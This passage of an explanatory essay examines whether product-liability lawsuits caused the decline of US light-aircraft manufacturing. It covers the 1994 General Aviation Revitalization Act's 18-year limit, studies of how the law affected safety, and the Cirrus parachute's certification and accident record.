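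By these figures, how much a manufacturer paid depended little on how well it built its airplanes. But Beech was reviewing its own products, and an investigator studying one crash may miss a weakness that shows up only in comparisons between models. Beech's record with its V-tail Bonanza gives some reason to doubt the company's findings.

Cessna's chairman, Russell Meyer, said in 1994 that unlimited exposure to lawsuits was the only reason his company had closed its single-engine lines. He was lobbying for the new law at the time, but Cessna then invested in building piston airplanes again, a plan Meyer announced on the day President Clinton signed the law.

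John Boswell and George Coats argued in a law journal in 1994 that lawsuits had "decimated" the industry, and they called the industry an ideal laboratory for testing legal reform. In their reply, Tarry and Truitt accepted that many suits were frivolous and costly but denied that liability was the main cause of the collapse.

They point out that the industry had collapsed before. Production peaked at nearly 16,000 aircraft in 1966 and fell below 8,000 by 1970, when strict liability was still new. They think manufacturers overbuilt in the late 1970s. High inflation encouraged dealers to buy airplanes, hoping to resell them at a profit. Veterans rushed to learn to fly before the government ended its subsidy for their training, and flight schools ordered airplanes to meet the demand. Then fuel prices soared in 1979, the prime lending rate reached 19 percent in 1981, and the economy shrank in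 1982. Manufacturers had to offer cheap loans to sell what they had already built.

Even John Baker, a friend of the industry and then president of AOPA, wrote in a 1988 letter that liability judgments were a symptom of the shortage of new aircraft. He blamed bad business decisions 15 to 20 years earlier and "some lousy products".

GAO's panel of experts gave liability a large role in the decline but listed several other causes. Owners could keep an airplane for 30 years or more, so the thousands built in the 1970s competed with new ones, which offered few important advances. Congress repealed the investment tax credit, which had made aircraft cheaper for businesses. People with money to spend on leisure turned to boats, skiing and sports cars, which took less training. Some pilots built their own airplanes from kits. The experts rated the price of a new aircraft the most important factor,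 but that price partly reflected the cost of lawsuits.

The timing favors Tarry and Truitt. If liability costs grew steadily from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, they came to less than $3,000 per aircraft in 1979, too little to start a collapse. By 1985, when AIN puts shipments at about 2,500, nine-tenths of the eventual drop had happened. Cessna had not yet stopped production, and the three manufacturers had not yet given their figure of $70,000 to $100,000.

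Demand for new airplanes was also bound to fall from its peak. A fleet of 200,000 aircraft that each last 40 years needs about 5,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. Exports would add to that, but shipments of almost 18,000 a year could continue only while the fleet kept growing. The fleet stopped growing as interest in flying declined. The number of student pilots fell by more than a third between 1980 and 1994, and hours flown fell by 22 percent between 1985 and 1994.

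The recession and the fall in flying do not easily explain why sales stayed so low for so long. Production more than doubled between the slump of 1970 and 1978, but it did not recover after 1982, although the economy grew for most of the decade. The stock of used airplanes probably explains some of this, and liability some of the rest. As output fell, manufacturers spread the cost of old lawsuits over fewer new airplanes, which raised prices and reduced sales further. Tarry and Truitt conclude that lawsuits made the decline deeper and perhaps longer. No study has measured how much of the decline lawsuits caused.

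### Whether lawsuits made airplanes safer

The V-tail Bonanza is the strongest example of a lawsuit correcting a dangerous design. Beech introduced it in 1947, with two slanted tail surfaces in place of the usual three, and built more than 10,000. In the early 1950s the company widened each surface by six inches at the front but did not move the front spar, the beam that ties the surface to the fuselage. That left the front fifteen inches of each surface without support. About 250 of the airplanes broke up in flight, killing more than 500 people. An otherwise identical version with a conventional tail had three such failures, a rate less than one-twentieth of the V-tail's.

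A government investigator recommended a redesign of Beech's V-tail Bonanza in 1956. An internal Beech study two years later found that a conventional tail would cost $1,047 more per airplane to build. Beech kept the V-tail, blamed pilots for flying too fast and won every lawsuit until 1985, when an Alabama jury found that the tail had killed Joseph Beyer, a professional pilot delivering a 1956 Bonanza to a new owner. Several people had seen the airplane break apart. Beech corrected the problem only after that verdict and another prominent crash.

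Tarry and Truitt's account relies heavily on an article in the trial lawyers' own magazine, so Beech might dispute parts of it. Still, although the government had certified the airplane and its investigators knew about the problem with the tail, it took decades of lawsuits to make Beech act.

Lawsuits also gave companies a reason to hide what they knew. After a Piper Cheyenne crashed at Shannon airport in Ireland, killing four passengers, a federal judge found that Piper had concealed, altered and destroyed evidence about the airplane's stability. He ruled that the company had lost its right to contest the case, and Piper agreed to a judgment of $10 million.

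Manufacturers argued that liability discouraged better designs because a safer new model could become evidence against the old one. The argument is legally plausible, since a plaintiff can use the new model to show that a safer design was feasible. US courts generally exclude evidence of improvements that a defendant made after an accident, so as not to discourage them, but California's supreme court held in 1974 that this rule did not apply to strict liability claims. The rule also does not usually cover improvements made before the accident, a serious gap when an airplane may crash 20 years after its maker sold it.

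The same rule can also push companies to improve. Once one manufacturer proves that a safer design works, its competitors risk losing suits if they do not adopt it. But this market had three large companies, all with thousands of old airplanes in service, and their incentive to leave designs alone may have been stronger. GAO's experts agreed that new airplanes of the period offered no important advances in safety. However, companies tend to cut research when their sales collapse, whatever their legal costs, so the stagnation does not show that liability was the cause.

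Two chapters of *The Liability Maze*, a 1991 book that Huber edited with the economist Robert Litan, used accident figures to try to settle whether liability had improved safety. Robert Martin found that the fatal accident rate fell more slowly from 1970 to 1989 than from 1950 to 1969, and concluded that strict liability had failed to improve safety. Tarry and Truitt answer that progress usually slows as an industry matures, because the easiest improvements come first. In the other chapter, Andrew Craig found that the fatality rate hardly changed between 1962 and 1986. He thought regulation and liability were too entangled to isolate the effect of either.

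Nelson and Drews estimate in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (2008) that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. If so, the 1998 rate of 7.1 accidents per 100,000 hours would otherwise have been between about 5.3 and 5.7. But they attribute the whole 90 percent fall in new aircraft sales to liability. If recession and overproduction caused half of that fall, liability would be responsible for only part of the extra accidents. Helland and Tabarrok argue in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that liability can also affect how carefully people fly, since it reduces what an accident costs owners.

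Legal scholars have argued about the same trade-off for products in general. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) contend that liability may do more harm than good for widely sold products. They argue that buyers already avoid dangerous products and regulators already set safety standards, so liability adds little further pressure, while its legal costs are very high. Audi's sales, for example, fell 69 percent after reports of its cars accelerating by themselves. They concede that buyers respond weakly when harm is rare or hard to trace to the product.

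The V-tail Bonanza fits that exception closely. About seven broke up each year, and Beech could blame the pilot every time. Pilots nicknamed the airplane the "doctor killer" because many doctors owned one. People kept buying it, and neither the market nor the regulator corrected the design.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call Polinsky and Shavell's evidence "surprisingly scant" and fault them for trusting markets and regulators too much. They also object that Polinsky and Shavell ignore the basic principle that a person wrongfully injured by a dangerous product should be able to hold its maker to account. They grant that liability law is expensive and sometimes unpredictable, but they want narrow repairs instead of abolition. The 18-year limit that Congress chose in 1994 was one such repair. Beyer's Bonanza was 23 years old when it broke up,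 so under that limit his family could have sued Beech over the original design only by proving that one of the law's exceptions applied.

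## The 1994 law that ended liability after 18 years

The General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA) is a statute of repose, a law that ends liability a fixed number of years after a maker delivers a product. An ordinary time limit on lawsuits starts when someone is hurt, but GARA's starts when the airplane leaves its maker, so the right to sue can expire before the accident happens.

Senator Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas, where the industry was centered, introduced a bill on aircraft liability in 1986. It was long and complicated and failed in three Congresses, so the manufacturers reduced their demands to a cutoff after a set number of years. Ed Bolen, her former aide, told AIN that the cutoff began at 12 years and then rose to 15. Senator Howard Metzenbaum, who strongly opposed limits on liability, asked for 18. When Kassebaum's side complained, he answered, "I'm coming down from infinity."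 According to congressional records, the House version set the cutoff at 15 years for piston aircraft. The final figure came from this bargaining, not from evidence on how long defects take to appear.

Trial lawyers opposed the bill, but the machinists' union lobbied for it because it wanted the factory jobs. Pilots supported it too, although they were the most likely to lose the right to sue. President Clinton gave jobs and economic growth as his reasons when he signed it on August 17, 1994 (Clinton 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

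### What the law says

The *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* is about three pages long, and the U.S. Congress has never amended it. It protects the makers of aircraft and aircraft parts. It applies to FAA-certified aircraft that had fewer than 20 passenger seats when first certified and were not on a scheduled passenger flight when they crashed. The law therefore covers business jets, helicopters and charter flights as well as small piston airplanes.

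The 18 years run from the day the maker delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or lessee, or to a dealer, and the accident must happen within that period for victims to sue. If Cessna delivered a 172 on March 1, 1980, the victims of a crash in February 1998 could sue Cessna over its design, but the victims of a crash in April 1998 could not.

A new part has its own 18-year clock, which starts when a mechanic finishes installing it. If an owner puts a new fuel pump into a 1970 airplane in 2000, anyone hurt in a crash that the pump causes can sue the pump's maker until 2018, but nobody aboard can sue over the original airframe. Rodriguez writes that maintenance also restarts the clock, but the law mentions only new parts that an owner adds or uses as replacements.

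The 18-year limit does not apply to people who were not aboard the aircraft, to passengers traveling for emergency medical treatment, or to claims under a written warranty that lasts longer than 18 years. According to Rodriguez, the exceptions for patients and bystanders were concessions, made because pilots had agreed to give up their rights and these groups had not. The same reasoning would protect ordinary passengers, such as a pilot's friend or someone on a charter flight, but the law makes no exception for them.

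Under the last exception, a plaintiff can sue over an old aircraft by proving that the maker knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld information it had to provide, and that the information bears on the cause of the harm. Rodriguez describes a case against Bell Helicopter over a 1976 helicopter that crashed in 1998, killing four people, after a part in its tail rotor failed. In 1989 Bell had asked the FAA to extend the required maintenance interval for that part from 4,000 to 5,000 flight hours. It did not mention at least five crashes of military helicopters caused by the same part. A California appeals court ruled that Bell could not use the 18-year limit to end the case before trial.

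Rodriguez thinks this exception would also have applied to Beech over the tail of its V-tail Bonanza, but that is less certain. The complaint must include specific facts about the concealment, and plaintiffs usually have to write it before they see the company's files. Beech could also have argued that government investigators already knew of the danger.

The law overrides any state law that would allow a later suit, but it leaves shorter state limits in place. It bars suits against a maker only "in its capacity as a manufacturer", so a company that repaired an old airplane badly can still be sued over the repair.

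Manufacturers justified the cutoff by arguing that a design fault would appear within 18 years. A House committee agreed, and pointed to the FAA's "cradle to grave" oversight of aircraft. Rodriguez adds that an airplane goes through at least 18 annual inspections in that time. But inspectors check whether an airplane still matches its approved design, and rarely whether the design is sound. V-tail Bonanzas passed inspections for almost four decades while their tails kept failing. Some faults, such as metal fatigue, also become more likely with age.

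### Production and lawsuits after 1994

Cessna had promised Congress that it would resume building piston airplanes if the bill passed. It broke ground on a factory in Independence, Kansas, in December 1994 and delivered the first new 172s in 1996. It later added two other old models, the 182 and 206. Piper came out of bankruptcy in 1995, and Beech increased its output. By 2001 Cessna alone had delivered 3,000 airplanes from its reopened piston lines, according to GAO.

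| Year | Airplanes shipped | Piston airplanes | Makers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,811 | about 14,000 | US |
| 1994 | 928 | 555 | US |
| 2000 | 2,816 | about 2,000 | US |
| 2024 | 3,162 | 1,772 | US and foreign |
| 2025 | 3,230 | 1,782 | US and foreign |

*The piston figure for 2000 is an estimate from GAO's statement that piston shipments rose nearly fourfold from 1994. The last two rows are from GAMA.*

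Shipments tripled in six years and then stopped growing. Piston production in 2025 was probably a little lower than in 2000, even though the recent figures include foreign makers. From 1994 through 2023, GAMA counted 43,446 piston airplanes and 13,481 turboprops, or about 1,900 propeller aircraft a year. Russell Meyer, who ran Cessna for decades, puts the average for 1960 to 1985 at about 7,500 a year.

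GAO's panel of experts rated GARA the most important reason for the recovery in manufacturing, but also credited the strong economy of the 1990s and the spread of fractional ownership, in which a company buys a share in an aircraft and can use that aircraft or a similar one at a few hours' notice. Fractional ownership programs had only 370 aircraft in 1999, nearly all jets, so they cannot explain the recovery in piston airplanes, which made up roughly three-quarters of the increase in shipments.

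Economic growth is a better candidate, but the economy had also grown for most of the 1980s without reviving the industry. There was no rush of new pilots either, since the number of private pilots fell by 13 percent between 1994 and 1998. The simplest explanation for the recovery in piston airplanes is that Cessna, once the largest maker, had sold none for ten years and flight schools needed to replace old trainers. Cessna's return added about 600 airplanes a year, around 40 percent of the increase. Its promise to Congress is stronger evidence linking that part of the recovery to GARA than anything in the national figures, although a company that had made such a promise to get a law passed could hardly have broken it.

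Lawsuits fell too. The large manufacturer that had about 900 suits open in the early 1980s told GAO it was defending about 80 in 2001. But that peak came more than ten years before GARA, and the number of accidents fell by over a third between 1982 and 1998. Rodriguez cites a fairer comparison from Cessna's general counsel, who estimated in 1997 that the company faced fewer than half as many new suits a year as in the five years before the law.

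Some of the liability moved to other businesses. Manufacturers' insurance premiums stabilized after 1994, but premiums for maintenance shops and for businesses that rent out airplanes and teach flying rose, and in some cases tripled. Rodriguez attributes the increases to lawyers who could no longer sue the makers of old airplanes and looked for other defendants.

### Why prices did not fall

The average price of a new piston aircraft rose from $162,000 in 1994 to $220,000 in 1999, which GAO calculated as a 25 percent increase after inflation. Manufacturers told GAO that they were selling more expensive, better-equipped airplanes, which would raise the average even if no single model cost more. Cessna's general counsel said that the 1997 model of the 172 cost $3,000 less than the 1986 model after inflation.

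That is a small saving beside the $70,000 to $100,000 per airplane that the manufacturers had blamed on lawsuits. It is about what one would expect if a new airplane's price reflects only the liability that the airplane itself adds. For an airplane that lasts 30 years, GARA removes the last 12 years of exposure, worth $12,600 at the rough 1986 figure of $1,050 a year. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that is worth about $3,900 when the airplane is sold. The new 172 also had better seats and a fuel-injected engine, so the comparison is rough.

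GARA mostly benefited companies by ending claims over airplanes they had already sold. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that the law ended the right to sue over about 65 percent of the fleet on the day it took effect, and over about 85 percent within a decade. A company freed from those claims has more money and is easier to finance or sell, but has little reason to lower its prices.

### Whether people fly more carefully when they cannot sue

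When GARA passed, trial lawyers predicted that more people would die. The accident rate fell instead, but it had been falling for decades. The economists Helland and Tabarrok tried to isolate the law's effect in a 2012 study, which followed a 2008 working paper.

They start from a simple model in which both sides can prevent accidents. The chance of avoiding an accident, Π, depends on the care the owner takes, *e*, and the care the maker takes, *q*. An accident causes a loss *L*, of which the maker pays a share *s* and the owner the rest. Extra care costs the owner *g(e)* and the maker *C(q)*. Each side adds care until a little more would cost as much as it saves that side:

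Owner: (1 − s) · L · ∂Π/∂e = g′(e)

Maker: s · L · ∂Π/∂q = C′(q)

For the best result for society, the maker and the owner should each weigh the full loss *L*. Suppose the maker pays 80 percent of a $1 million loss, and a $500 precaution by the owner would cut the risk of an accident by one in a thousand. The precaution saves $1,000 on average, but the owner gets only $200 of that and so has no financial reason to take it. Economists call this moral hazard. If the maker pays nothing, the owner has the right incentive to take precautions, but the maker has none.

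A change in liability law normally alters how much care both makers and users take, so researchers cannot tell from a change in accidents which side responded. GARA makes it possible to separate the two responses because an 18-year-old airplane was designed and built long ago, and only its owner and pilot can still respond to the loss of the right to sue.

Helland and Tabarrok combined FAA registration records with accident records for 1982 to 2003, covering more than 210,000 airplanes and 4 million aircraft-years (one aircraft-year is one airplane in one year). They sampled 20,000 of these airplanes, for a total of 367,176 aircraft-years. Because accidents are rare, they drew half of the sample from airplanes that had crashed during the period, then weighted the results to match the true share of such airplanes, 13 percent.

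They then compared airplanes over 18 with younger ones, before and after 1994. If older airplanes became safer relative to younger ones only after the law, the end of liability is a likely reason. They also adjusted for model, year of manufacture, calendar year, type of owner and the usual change in risk with age. The working paper's preferred estimate is that losing the right to sue cut an airplane's annual chance of an accident by about 11 percent, from a base of 0.74 percent. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives 13.6 percent for the published version.

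The working paper reports several other tests.

| Comparison | Change in accident risk | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes over and under 18, before and after 1994 | −11.2% | Yes |
| Airplanes reaching 18 after 1994 | −11.6% | Yes |
| Airplanes over and under 18, with an imaginary law passed in 1987 | about +8% | No |
| Airplanes aged 17 and 19 only | −15.8% | No |

Helland and Tabarrok tested an imaginary 1987 law as a placebo. If something else about turning 18 made airplanes safer, the imaginary law would also appear to reduce accidents, but it did not. They also searched for the year in which the pattern changed most sharply and found it was 1994.

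Airplanes aged 17 and 19 should be the closest match, since they differ by only two years of wear. Comparing them gives a larger but much less precise estimate than the main one. It is compatible with anything from a 39 percent fall in accidents to a 10 percent rise, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main result. The main estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 1 percent to a fall of about 23 percent. The estimated fall varies between 10 and 19 percent depending on how the calculation describes the effect of age.

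### How owners and pilots changed their behavior

Helland and Tabarrok found that owners retired old airplanes sooner after losing the right to sue, and the share still in active use fell by about 5 percent. This is the opposite of entrenchment. In terms of Stavins's scrapping model, the right to sue is part of what a year of flying is worth to the owner, so an owner who loses it scraps the airplane sooner. The effect was small compared with the other pressures on the fleet, whose average age kept rising.

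Night flying seems to have fallen much more, though the working paper's estimate of a 67 percent drop in the share of hours flown at night is hard to believe. The data come from an FAA survey that gave averages for each model, not for individual airplanes, and only two years of the data came after the law. A drop in night flying would matter because 28 percent of night accidents killed someone, compared with 15 percent of daytime ones. Total hours flown also fell by about 8 percent, but that result was not statistically significant.

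The working paper also reports more use of seat belts, more flight plans and more regular inspections. To measure these, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, reasoning that bad weather affects careful and careless pilots alike. In these accidents, pilots of airplanes without liability were 13 percentage points more likely to have filed a flight plan. These calculations do not adjust for the year, so a general rise in seat-belt use or flight plans after 1994 would look like an effect of the law. A combined measure of precautions that does adjust for the year rose by about 10 percent in the weather accidents and by less than 2 percent in all accidents.

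The two versions of the study differ on which accidents became rarer. In the working paper, only minor accidents did, and they nearly disappeared, an effect that Helland and Tabarrok themselves thought too large to trust. The paper's estimate that an 11 percent fall would mean 58 fewer deaths a year also doesn't fit well with a fall confined to minor accidents. According to Tabarrok's post, the published version found that both minor and major accidents fell when no mechanical failure was involved. That is more persuasive, since those are the accidents pilots can do most to prevent, but the result changed enough between drafts to call for some caution.

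Pilots are also in the airplane, which gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than any change in their chance of winning a lawsuit. It is therefore more plausible that the law affected minor accidents, or how often people fly, than that it affected fatal crashes.

### Whether the law encouraged safer designs

Helland and Tabarrok measured how people used existing airplanes, so their result cannot show whether makers designed better or worse airplanes after 1994. They also assumed that a maker's care ends when the airplane leaves the factory, although makers keep issuing warnings and supplying parts. If makers did less of this for old airplanes after the law, owners must have become even more careful than the study suggests.

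In theory GARA modestly weakens a manufacturer's incentive to design safely, since the company will never pay for accidents after an aircraft's eighteenth year. If the risk is constant over a 30-year life and the company discounts future costs at 5 percent a year, the years after the cutoff account for about a quarter of the liability it would otherwise expect. Under the 12-year limit that manufacturers first wanted, the share would be over 40 percent.

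The best evidence that the law encouraged innovation is a single case. Unison Industries made magnetos, the old-fashioned devices that supply the spark in most piston aircraft engines. Before 1985 it was developing an electronic ignition that would have improved engine performance and needed less maintenance. A Unison executive told Congress that the company had held it back because a better system would "draw into question the soundness" of the magnetos it had already sold. After GARA passed, Unison spent $3 million developing the system and brought it to market. The company said it would not have done so without the law.

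Unison benefited from the law it praised, and it could still be sued over magnetos less than 18 years old. But its account fits the timing, and it did not need to return to light aircraft because it had a healthy business in jets and military equipment. Electronic ignition spread slowly. The European data sheet for Cessna's 172S did not list it until 2025. GAMA reported that manufacturers' research spending rose by more than 150 percent in the five years after the law, from a very low base.

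The law could also improve safety by putting more new airplanes into the fleet. Nelson and Drews argue that high prices during the liability years led to an older fleet and a shift toward homebuilt airplanes, which have more accidents. Both trends should have eased after 1994, but only to the extent that new airplanes became more plentiful or cheaper. With fewer than 2,000 new piston airplanes a year, the effect on the fleet's average age was slight.

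### Why so few new makers entered before 1994

If liability for old airplanes was what kept new ones off the market, a company with no old airplanes should have had a great advantage. After Cessna left in 1986, a newcomer could have taken over the largest share of the market, but few companies tried.

French makers of trainers and American newcomers selling kits for homebuilt airplanes were partial exceptions, but the French already had approved designs in production, and homebuilt airplanes need no type certificate. Hardly anyone was willing to develop and certify a completely new light airplane, which suggests that the cost of doing so, relative to the size of the market, was a bigger constraint than liability for old airplanes.

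Suppose, as an invented example, that a new design costs $50 million to develop and certify, and that the company wins a fifth of the US piston market for ten years. That cost comes to about $45,000 per airplane if the market stays at its 1994 level of 555 airplanes a year, and about $1,800 at the 1978 level of 14,000. GARA saved a new maker perhaps a few thousand dollars per airplane, and it could not end any claim against that maker until 18 years after its first delivery.

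Liability may still have discouraged newcomers in other ways. A new company needed an engine, and the main engine makers had to charge enough to cover their liability for engines they had already sold. Several suppliers besides Unison told Congress that they had stayed out of light aviation for fear of lawsuits. Insurers were pulling back, and a start-up, unlike Cessna, could not carry much of its own risk. GARA gave a newcomer no protection for its first 18 years.

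The law may have mattered to newcomers mainly as a sign that the market would recover. Bolen thinks it encouraged the Klapmeier brothers, who were making kits at the time, to develop a certified airplane. Their company, Cirrus, delivered 691 piston airplanes in 2025, according to FLYING's *Cirrus Again Tops GA Aircraft Deliveries in 2025*. That was 39 percent of the piston airplanes GAMA counted.

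## The Cirrus SR20 and SR22: new safety equipment from a new manufacturer

In 1994 Cirrus, the Klapmeier brothers' kit-aircraft company, unveiled the SR20, a four-seater with fixed landing gear and a composite structure, and set out to certify it. Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus at 25* lists safety features including seats and structure that absorb energy in a crash and a parachute that lowers the whole airplane. Alan Klapmeier had survived a midair collision in 1985 that killed the other pilot.

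The FAA approved the SR20 in October 1998, and deliveries began in mid-1999, five years after the unveiling. According to AVweb's *Cirrus Design SR-20 Closing on Certification* (1998), Cirrus had 195 advance orders in summer 1998 at a price of $168,800, worth only about $33 million in total. In 2001 Crescent Capital, an investment firm backed by a bank in Bahrain, bought a majority of the company for about $100 million. That money paid for much more than certification, but Cirrus had to raise it as a newcomer to a market of about 2,000 piston airplanes a year.

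NASA had already done some of the research. In the 1980s its engineers found that if the outer part of a wing is set at a lower angle than the inner part, it keeps flying after the inner part stalls. The ailerons, the surfaces that roll the airplane, are on the outer part, so the pilot keeps control for longer. Cirrus built the SR20's wing this way. The company also belonged to a NASA consortium, begun in 1994, in which companies shared research on composites, cockpit displays and crash protection.

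### How the FAA accepted the parachute

A stalled airplane can drop one wing and start to spin, descending in a tight corkscrew. Part 23 required a single-engine airplane to recover from a spin of one turn or three seconds, whichever took longer, within one more turn. Alternatively, the manufacturer could show that the airplane resisted spinning even when a pilot badly misused the controls.

Cirrus asked the FAA to accept the parachute instead. The FAA had approved an earlier version for small Cessnas, but only as an extra. Cirrus proposed comparing the altitude that similar airplanes typically lose in a two-turn spin with the altitude an SR20 loses from the stall until its parachute is fully open, including a three-second delay for the pilot to react. If the SR20 lost no more altitude, the parachute would count as equally safe.

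*Equivalent of safety for Spin requirement* (2004), a paper by Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, reproduces a memorandum that gives the FAA's reasoning. FAA staff reviewed 1,771 stall and spin accidents going back to 1972. Only 130 began above the height at which airplanes circle an airport to land, which the staff took as the minimum for recovery. After they set aside airplanes approved for deliberate spins and accidents involving weather, nine remained in which the required spin recovery could have helped. Nearly half of the 1,771 accidents involved airplanes that had passed much tougher spin tests.

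These accident figures leave out pilots who spin at a safe height and recover, a weakness the FAA partly acknowledged. Spins at that height may be rare among accidents partly because the test works.

The FAA also worried that a manufacturer with a parachute would neglect its airplane's stall behavior, so it did not accept the parachute alone. The SR20 had to stay controllable in a stall with the stick held fully back, and tolerate small rudder errors. The parachute had to open in no more altitude than similar airplanes need to recover from a one-turn spin, and Cirrus had to instruct pilots in the flight manual to use it if they lost control. The FAA's *Special Conditions; Ballistic Recovery Systems Cirrus SR-20 Installation* (1997) set separate standards for the parachute.

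Strictly requiring the spin test would have discouraged the wing that Cirrus chose. NASA's research indicated that a wing shape that makes spins less likely can also make them harder to recover from. A strict rule would have favored recovery over prevention, even though pilots near the ground seldom have time to recover.

European regulators wanted actual spin tests. Cirrus flew more than 60 spins and recovered within one turn each time, but lost 1,200 to 1,800 feet, while the parachute needs about 920 feet from a one-turn spin. Recovery also required the pilot to push the control fully forward while the nose pointed at the ground, which few private pilots would do by instinct. Cirrus therefore proposed removing the spin-recovery instructions from the manual and telling pilots to use the parachute instead. The regulators still had not settled the matter in March 2004, more than five years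 after the FAA's approval.

Getting regulatory credit for a safety device can cost a company more than fitting it as an extra. According to the NTSB, Cirrus flight-tested the SR20's parachute at speeds from 62 to 137 knots and after one turn of a spin. Flight International gave the descent rate as 24 feet per second at sea level, about the speed of an object dropped from nine feet. AOPA's *FAA flight testing not required for Cirrus jet's parachute system* explains that Cirrus claimed no credit toward Part 23 for the parachute on its later jet, and that the FAA planned to approve it without flight tests.

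### A poor early record

The SR20 and the faster SR22, which followed in 2001, at first had more fatal accidents per hour than the rest of general aviation.

| Period | Cirrus fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | General aviation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 29 accidents | SR22 2.3, SR20 2.6 | not given | Aviation Safety |
| To about 2012 | 1.6 | 1.2 | Aviation Consumer |
| 12 months to October 2014 | 0.32 | 1.2 | AVweb |
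| Three years to 2017 | 0.78 | 0.80 to 0.98 | Aviation Consumer |
| 2018 | 0.6 | 0.80 | Aviation Consumer |

Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus Examined* reviewed more than 500 accident reports on 11 models. Of the 172 Cirrus accidents, 83 were fatal, the highest share in the group, but Cirrus's total accident rate was only about half the general aviation average. The Columbia, a similar fast composite airplane without a parachute, had a slightly lower fatal accident rate than the Cirrus, and its pilots had about as much experience.

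Nearly two dozen of the fatal Cirrus accidents appeared to involve a stall or spin, compared with eight for the Mooney and six for the Cessna 182. More Cirruses were flying than some of the other models, but the FAA had accepted the Cirrus design mainly because it expected fewer such accidents.

The FAA had also predicted that some pilots would crash while trying to save the airplane instead of using the parachute, as some military crews had done with ejection seats. Rick Beach, who studies accidents for the Cirrus Owners and Pilots Association (COPA), later estimated that more than 125 people had died in accidents where the parachute would probably have worked but nobody tried it, according to AOPA's *Pull early, pull often*.

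### The change in training

Sixteen fatal crashes in 2011 led Cirrus to rewrite its training so that pilots decide in advance when they will use the parachute. Trainees pull a real handle in a simulator, and after takeoff they call out the height at which the parachute becomes usable. AVweb's *What The Frederick Crash Reveals About Cirrus Accident Trends* describes Beach's advice to think "not yet" about the parachute instead of "no". COPA encouraged its members to applaud pilots who had used it. In the 1990s the FAA had called the parachute a device of last resort, and the safety record improved after pilots stopped treating it that way.

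There were three fatal accidents in 2014, in more than a million hours of flying. Comparing the worst year with the best exaggerates the change, but the fatal accident rate also fell substantially between longer periods. In a 2012 presentation, Cirrus counted 84 fatal accidents in about 5.5 million hours, or about 1.5 per 100,000 hours. COPA's *Cirrus Accident Statistics* reports 21 in 2.7 million hours over a later three-year period, or about 0.8 per 100,000. The rate fell by about half, while the general aviation rate fell by about a fifth.

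COPA lists 23 parachute saves from 2015 through 2017, a period with 20 fewer fatal accidents than expected. The parachute could explain the whole improvement only if almost all of those 23 flights would otherwise have killed someone. Some of the pilots could probably have landed in a field, so better judgment and the general improvement in flying safety must account for part of it.

The current fatal accident rate is uncertain because Cirrus no longer shares its flying hours with everyone who asks. Durden (2025), in *Cirrus Safety*, counted six fatal SR22 accidents worldwide in 2024 and none in the SR20, with more than 10,000 airplanes in service. If each flew about 170 hours, as in 2014, the rate was about 0.35 per 100,000 hours. COPA's numbered list of fatal accidents went from 170 in April 2023 to 194 in February 2026, which gives a rate of about 0.5 on the same assumption. Both estimates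 are below the US general aviation rate of 0.57 for 2024, though the second is only slightly lower.

### What the parachute has done

COPA counted 153 saves and 309 survivors as of November 2026. Its *CAPS Event #177*, which runs to August, lists 177 uses of the parachute, including 151 saves. In at least 13 of the other 26, the airplane was too low for the parachute to work. In a few, the system failed, including one in Arizona in 2021 when the rocket did not fire and the pilot landed on a dirt road. Two people died in England in February 2026 in an airplane that came down under its parachute by power lines, and investigators have not yet explained why the pilot used the parachute.

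The number of survivors is larger than the number of lives saved, because some of these people would have survived a forced landing. Most of the recent saves that COPA describes began with an engine failure or a fire, not with a spin, which was the FAA's concern when it accepted the parachute. The parachute needs at least 400 feet of altitude in level flight, and more in a spin, so it often cannot help a pilot who stalls on the last turn before landing.

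Some critics argued that the parachute encouraged pilots to take risks. Most owners who answered an *Aviation Consumer* survey denied it, but Beach said that he flew more direct routes over rough country because he had a parachute. A Cirrus executive told AOPA that single-engine flight at night or in cloud need not be an unreasonable risk in a Cirrus. Nobody has measured how much any added risk-taking reduces the parachute's safety benefit.

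### Electronic displays in place of dials

Cirrus was also among the first makers to fit light airplanes with a glass cockpit, in which computer screens replace the dials. By 2006 more than 90 percent of new piston airplanes had one. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010) summarizes the agency's study of whether the screens made flying safer.

Researchers compared single-engine airplanes of the same makes and models, built from 2002 to 2006, with and without the screens. They counted accidents from 2002 to 2008 and estimated flight hours for 2006 and 2007 from the FAA's survey of owners. The sample size comes from AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010), the accident counts from Trescott's *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* (2010), and the hourly rates from Plane & Pilot.

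| | Glass cockpit | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002 to 2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002 to 2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006 and 2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, 2006 and 2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The total accident rates were about the same, but the fatal accident rate was more than twice as high with glass cockpits. The NTSB attributed much of the difference to how people used the airplanes. Flight schools flew more of the airplanes with dials, and students often damage an airplane in a low-speed landing without killing anyone. Owners of glass-cockpit airplanes made longer trips and flew more in cloud, where accidents are less common but more often fatal.

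Suppose, using invented numbers, that instruction has 4.5 accidents per 100,000 hours, 0.2 of them fatal, and long trips have 3.5, 1.2 of them fatal, regardless of the type of cockpit. A fleet that spends 80 percent of its hours on instruction and the rest on long trips would have 4.3 accidents per 100,000 hours, 0.4 of them fatal. A fleet that spends 20 percent on instruction would have 3.7, 1.0 of them fatal. The second fleet has a lower accident rate but more than twice the fatal accident rate, even though the screens make no difference.

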